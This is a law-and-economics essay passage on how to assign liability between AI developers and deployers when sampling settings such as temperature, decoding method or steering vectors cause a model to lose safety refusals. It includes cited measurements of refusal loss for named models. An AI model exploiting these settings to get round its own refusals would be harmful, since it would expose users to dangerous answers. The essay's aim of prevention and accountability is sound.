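| Precaution | Cost of the precaution | Refusals lost | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 81 | $4,050 | $4,050 |
| Deployer lowers the temperature to zero | $2,000 in lost value | 0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Developer installs the gate | $25 | 17 | $850 | $875 |
| Deployer installs the gate alone | $5,000 | 17 | $850 | $5,850 |

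The developer's gate is the cheapest option because the developer builds it once for all its customers. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service had more than 18,000 customer organisations by late 2023. At the invented prices, 18,000 deployers installing their own gates would spend $90 million a month, compared with $450,000 for the developer. Once the gate is running, the deployer should leave the temperature alone, because changing it would cost the deployer $2,000 and prevent $850 of harm.

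The case for the gate is also robust, because preventing a single $50 harm covers its $25 cost, even if nearly all the other lost refusals are harmless. The case for lowering the temperature is much more sensitive to how many lost refusals do harm, since it pays only if more than 40 of the 81 do. It also depends on the model. Howard and colleagues' best combination of model and benchmark lost about 21 refusals in every 1,000, and their worst lost about 160. If each lost refusal did $50 of harm, the totals would be $1,050 and $8,000. Without a gate, a deployer should keep the high temperature in the first case and lower it in the second.

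### What each rule leads the companies to do

Suppose that both companies know these figures but make no deal with each other.

| Rule | Who pays for the harm | Likely response | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Developer | Developer installs the gate, or withdraws the setting | $875, or $2,000 |
| Choice | Deployer | Deployer lowers the temperature | $2,000 |
| Range that includes 2.0 | Developer | Developer installs the gate | $875 |
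| Range that stops short of 2.0 | Deployer | Deployer lowers the temperature | $2,000 |
| Warning, once given | Deployer | Deployer lowers the temperature | $2,000 |
| Joint | Both, by fault | Developer installs the gate | $875 |

Under the exposure rule, the developer compares $4,050 with $875 and installs the gate. It could also withdraw the temperature setting, which would reduce its bill to zero but cost the deployer $2,000. The deployer would pay up to $2,000 to keep the setting, and keeping it costs the developer $875, so any price between the two would leave both better off. A developer that sells to thousands of customers on standard terms may never learn what the setting is worth to this deployer, and may withdraw it.

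Under the choice rule, the deployer gives up $2,000 of value to avoid $4,050 of liability. It would do better to buy the gate from the developer. With the gate it would still owe $850, so it would pay up to $1,150 for a gate that costs the developer $25. A deal at any price between $25 and $1,150 would cut the total cost by $1,125.

Under the range rule, the developer largely decides the outcome when it writes the documentation. Supporting a temperature of 2.0 costs it $875, while a range that stops at 1.0 costs it nothing in this example, so it will choose the narrower range unless customers pay for more. Howard and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 97% of its greedy refusals at a temperature of 1.5 on every benchmark, but only about 92% at 2.0. A limit of 1.5 may therefore be sensible, since it would avoid most of that model's losses and still leave the deployer some variety.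 The developer would be responsible for the few refusals still lost at 1.5.

Under the warning rule, the developer gives a warning, which costs almost nothing, and the deployer lowers the temperature. This is better than the choice rule in that the deployer learns of the risk. But once it has warned, the developer has no reason to spend $25 on the gate unless somebody offers to buy it. Courts can correct this by letting the victim also argue that the model's design was defective, a claim that the *Webb* defence doesn't defeat.

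Under the joint rule, the developer installs the gate even if it expects to bear a tiny share of the loss. If that share is s, the developer pays 4,050s without the gate and 25 + 850s with it, so the gate is cheaper whenever s exceeds 25/3,200, or about 0.8%. If there were no gate, lowering the temperature would be worthwhile for the deployer only if it expected to bear more than 49% of the loss. Dividing the loss by fault helps because a court would assign a larger share to a company that skipped a precaution worth its cost.

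### When bargaining would change the result

If the companies could bargain freely, they would reach the $875 outcome under any of these rules. This applies the Coase theorem, which FindLaw illustrates with Calabresi's 1968 statement that bargains would cure all misallocations if people were rational and nothing obstructed a deal. The legal rule would still determine who pays. The deployer would buy the gate under the choice rule, while the developer would fund it under the exposure rule and perhaps raise its prices.

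Calabresi and Melamed stress that free bargaining requires perfect knowledge as well as costless negotiation. A deployer that doesn't know temperature affects refusals won't lower it or ask for a gate, so the choice rule could easily leave all $4,050 of harm in place. Even well-informed companies won't make a deal if arranging it costs more than the $1,125 a month it saves. A developer can reduce that cost by offering the gate as an option at a fixed price, but the deployer still has to know why it should want the gate.

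### Who pays for the remaining $850

Even the best outcome in the example leaves 17 lost refusals. If companies were liable only when careless, neither would owe anything for them, because each took every precaution worth its cost. The victims would bear the $850 loss. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) distinguish liability for such losses, which they call residual liability, from primary liability, and treat the allocation of both as a way to influence how the parties behave.

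Who pays for the remaining harm matters because the deployer decides how much to use the high temperature. Suppose its app's screen for diet questions receives 200 of the 1,000 dangerous requests but accounts for only $100 of the $2,000 in value. Even with the gate, that screen causes about $170 of harm, so the deployer should lower the temperature there. It will do so if it pays for the remaining harm, but if the developer pays, the deployer has no reason to unless the developer charges extra for high-temperature requests.

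Shavell makes the same point about accidents in general. A party that can escape liability by being careful will do too much of a risky activity, because it ignores the harm that care cannot prevent. This is a good argument for making the deployer bear that residual harm once the developer has installed the gate and disclosed the remaining failure rate. The joint rule allows this, since the victim can still collect from either company, but a court cannot divide the loss "by fault" when neither company is at fault. A statute that adopts the joint rule should therefore specify who bears the residual harm.

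### Open weights and an insolvent deployer

If the deployer runs downloaded weights on its own server, the developer cannot install the $25 gate there, and the best remaining choice is for the deployer to lower the temperature. The exposure rule now works badly because the developer would owe $4,050 that it could avoid only by not releasing the weights, and the deployer would have no reason to act. The choice rule would lead the deployer to lower the temperature, provided it knows about the risk. Williams and colleagues add that a business with access to the weights may be better able to find and fix the risks of its own changes than one that works through an API.

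The developer can still help by publishing the gate's code with the weights. If that reduced the deployer's installation cost from $5,000 to less than $1,150, the gate would be a better choice than lowering the temperature. The developer has no legal reason to publish the code under the choice rule, but under the joint rule a court could treat the failure to release a cheap, known safeguard as fault.

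Now suppose the developer hosts the model, but the deployer has only $800 to pay claims. Under the choice rule, the deployer keeps the temperature at 2.0, because it would rather lose $800 than give up $2,000 of value. It wouldn't buy the $25 gate either, because it would still owe $850, more than it has. The victims would be uncompensated for $3,250 of their $4,050 in losses. Shavell calls an injurer's inability to pay in full the "judgment-proof problem."

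The range and warning rules fail in the same way whenever they put the loss on the deployer. The exposure and joint rules do better because they make the developer pay, which leads it to install the gate. Under the joint rule, the developer also has reason to ask whether its customers are insured. That protects victims but could shut out small companies that cannot get insurance.

### A deployer that alone knows its users are children

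Suppose the app is popular with children, so a harmful answer does $200 of harm instead of $50, and only the deployer knows this. The developer's gate would still leave 17 lost refusals, which would do $3,400 of harm and bring the total cost to $3,425. Lowering the temperature still costs $2,000, so the deployer is now the cheapest avoider, although the model hasn't changed. This is true whenever each lost refusal does more than about $116 of harm.

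The exposure rule leads to the wrong result here. The developer assumes the users are adults and installs the gate. The deployer leaves the temperature at 2.0 because someone else pays. The developer would pay the deployer to lower it, but doesn't know it has a reason to. The range rule leads to the same wrong result if the documented range includes 2.0, unless the developer limits that range to products for adults.

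The choice rule leads the deployer to lower the temperature, and the joint rule does too if the court measures fault by what each company knew. The developer took the precaution that made sense given what it knew, while the deployer refused to spend $2,000 to prevent $3,400 of harm to children. A court should assign the deployer most or all of that loss. But the deployer's private knowledge does not excuse a developer that failed to install a $25 gate, because the gate was worth having for adults too.

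### Two settings that are each safe alone

Llama-3.1-8B provides a real example of settings that interact. With its default method for shortening the list of candidate tokens, a temperature of 2.0 produced garbled text that was useless but also unlikely to contain a usable drug dose. Howard and colleagues substituted a newer method, which reduced refusals only slightly at a temperature of 1.0 but made the output at 2.0 usable and therefore more dangerous.

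In an extreme version, each change alone loses no refusals but the two together lose 81. Undoing either change would prevent all the harm, so each caused the whole loss under the ordinary test of causation. If the deployer made one change and the developer made the other, the choice rule does not settle which of them is responsible. Separate warnings about each setting would not cover the combination. The range rule works only if the developer documents combinations, because two values can each be within a safe range and still be unsafe together. Four settings with ten possible values each have 10,000 combinations, so a developer could realistically test and document only a few complete configurations.

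The joint rule can handle this case, but the court still needs a way to split the loss. Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, proposes to divide liability by how much each party's actions made the accident more likely, instead of by blame. One way to put a number on that is to average a setting's effect over the two possible orders in which the companies could have made their changes. If setting A alone loses a refusals, setting B alone loses b, and both together lose c, then

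share of A = ½[a + (c − b)]

and B's share is the rest. (Economists know this as the Shapley value.) With a and b at zero and c at 81, each company answers for 40.5 lost refusals, or $2,025.

An equal split doesn't account for who could have seen the danger. If the deployer had been using a temperature of 2.0 for months and the developer then changed the default method on its own servers, the developer could see both settings and made the later, dangerous change, so it should bear more than half. If the deployer added a steering vector to downloaded weights, only the deployer could see the whole configuration. Friedman's measure is a good starting point for the split, which a court could adjust for each party's knowledge.

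### Where scholars disagree

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, would rely heavily on product liability and treat a model's developer as a component maker. Sharkey reads the Supreme Court's *DeVries* decision as placing a duty on the cheapest cost avoider, and concludes that a developer may be liable even when somebody else introduces the danger. Sharkey's example is an image generator whose developer learns that customers are training it further on child abuse images. This conclusion goes beyond *DeVries*, which is limited to maritime law and to products that require a dangerous part. The argument about incentives is persuasive for hosted models, where the developer can often act cheaply, but less so for models whose weights the developer no longer controls.

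Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. That matters most for open weights, whose developer may earn nothing from the businesses that use them. A court applying negligence could count those businesses' gains in the developer's favour, while the exposure rule would make the developer liable for all the harm regardless of those gains.

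Sharkey also expects liability to reveal risks, just as lawsuits push drug makers to keep studying a drug after it goes on sale. Ramakrishnan instead expects developers to avoid investigating risks when the findings could be used against them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the rule. Under the exposure rule, the developer pays whether or not it knew about the lost refusals, so measuring them mainly helps it find the cheapest precaution. If liability depends on what the developer knew, a bad test result becomes evidence against it. The range rule rewards measurement directly, at least for developers whose customers want a wide range. Both scholars think lawsuits are not enough and also want safety oversight before release.

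Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, while leaving the split between developer and deployer mostly to contract. They base the proposal on an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, each judging two of four accidents. About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Participants shifted blame from the AI to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. Joint liability would protect a victim when the blame moves to a user who can't pay, but not when it moves to the victim.

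In one of the four accidents, which resembles the fitness case, a man with kidney problems follows an AI-generated weight-loss plan that a friend gave him. Participants put an average of 64% of the fault on the victim, although the researchers had written the story to suggest 50%. In a state that bars recovery at 50% fault, he would receive nothing. The joint rule therefore works only as well as the jury divides fault, and a jury may be hard on someone who took medical risks on an app's advice.

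People often worry that, under joint liability, jurors will invent fault against a rich company so that the victim gets paid. When the researchers explained a rule with a sharp threshold and showed its financial effect, the share of verdicts on the side of the threshold that favored the victim rose by about 4 percentage points. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the participants worked alone online and, for one of the rules, the data are compatible with a rise of almost 15 points.

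*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that rules that attribute harm to a particular party fail when human and AI contributions are too entangled to separate. It proposes placing liability on whoever can best control the risk in advance, giving a safe harbour to companies that follow a diligent process, and guaranteeing compensation for harm in high-impact fields. Entanglement is a less severe problem for settings than for many other AI harms, because an expert can change one setting and run the question again. A safe harbour for deployers that test refusals after each change would usefully encourage such testing. But if every careful company is protected, guaranteed compensation needs another source of money, such as insurance or a public fund.

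### Proving which settings were in force

Each rule depends on facts about the configuration when the model gave the harmful answer. A court must know whether the developer had exposed the setting under the exposure rule, and who selected the value under the choice rule. Under the range and warning rules, it must also know what the value was. Under the joint rule, a victim who has proved that both companies are liable can collect before they settle their shares, but without these facts the companies have no basis for dividing the liability. If nobody recorded the settings, a court cannot properly apply any of the five rules and has to rely on presumptions.

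A useful log identifies the model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the filter thresholds and any steering vector, with its layers and strength. It should record the values the software actually applied, because a reseller may drop or change what the deployer requested. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends an auditable chain from source data to action, with a separate entry each time one AI agent hands work to another. The same practice would help when a request passes from a deployer through a reseller to a host. The company that runs the token-picking software can keep the most important part of this record with almost no extra work. If that part is missing, a court should presume the facts against that company.

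Even a complete log does not allow a perfect replay. Howard and colleagues found that greedy decoding in vLLM, the serving program they used, is not exactly repeatable, because computations stored from earlier requests can occasionally change the output. An expert would still have to run the model many times with the logged settings and many times with the defaults, then compare how often it answers.

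That comparison gives a probability that the changed setting caused the answer, not a certainty. If the model answers at rate r₁ with the changed setting and at a lower rate r₀ with the default, the probability is roughly

q = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

Howard and colleagues' results give a rough range for q. For a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 2.0, q is about 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% for Qwen2.5-7B, based on the share of refused prompts that each model answered at least once in ten tries.

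Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable for the whole loss if q exceeds 50% and for nothing otherwise. On these figures, a deployer that raised Llama's temperature would pay for every harmful answer, and one that raised Qwen's would pay for none. Shavell points out that a party who expects to stay below the threshold has no reason to reduce the risk. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to q. Here, the Llama deployer would pay about $40 of each $50 loss and the Qwen deployer about $16. Proportional liability suits sampling settings because they change the probability of a harmful answer, but a court can calculate q only if somebody recorded the temperature.
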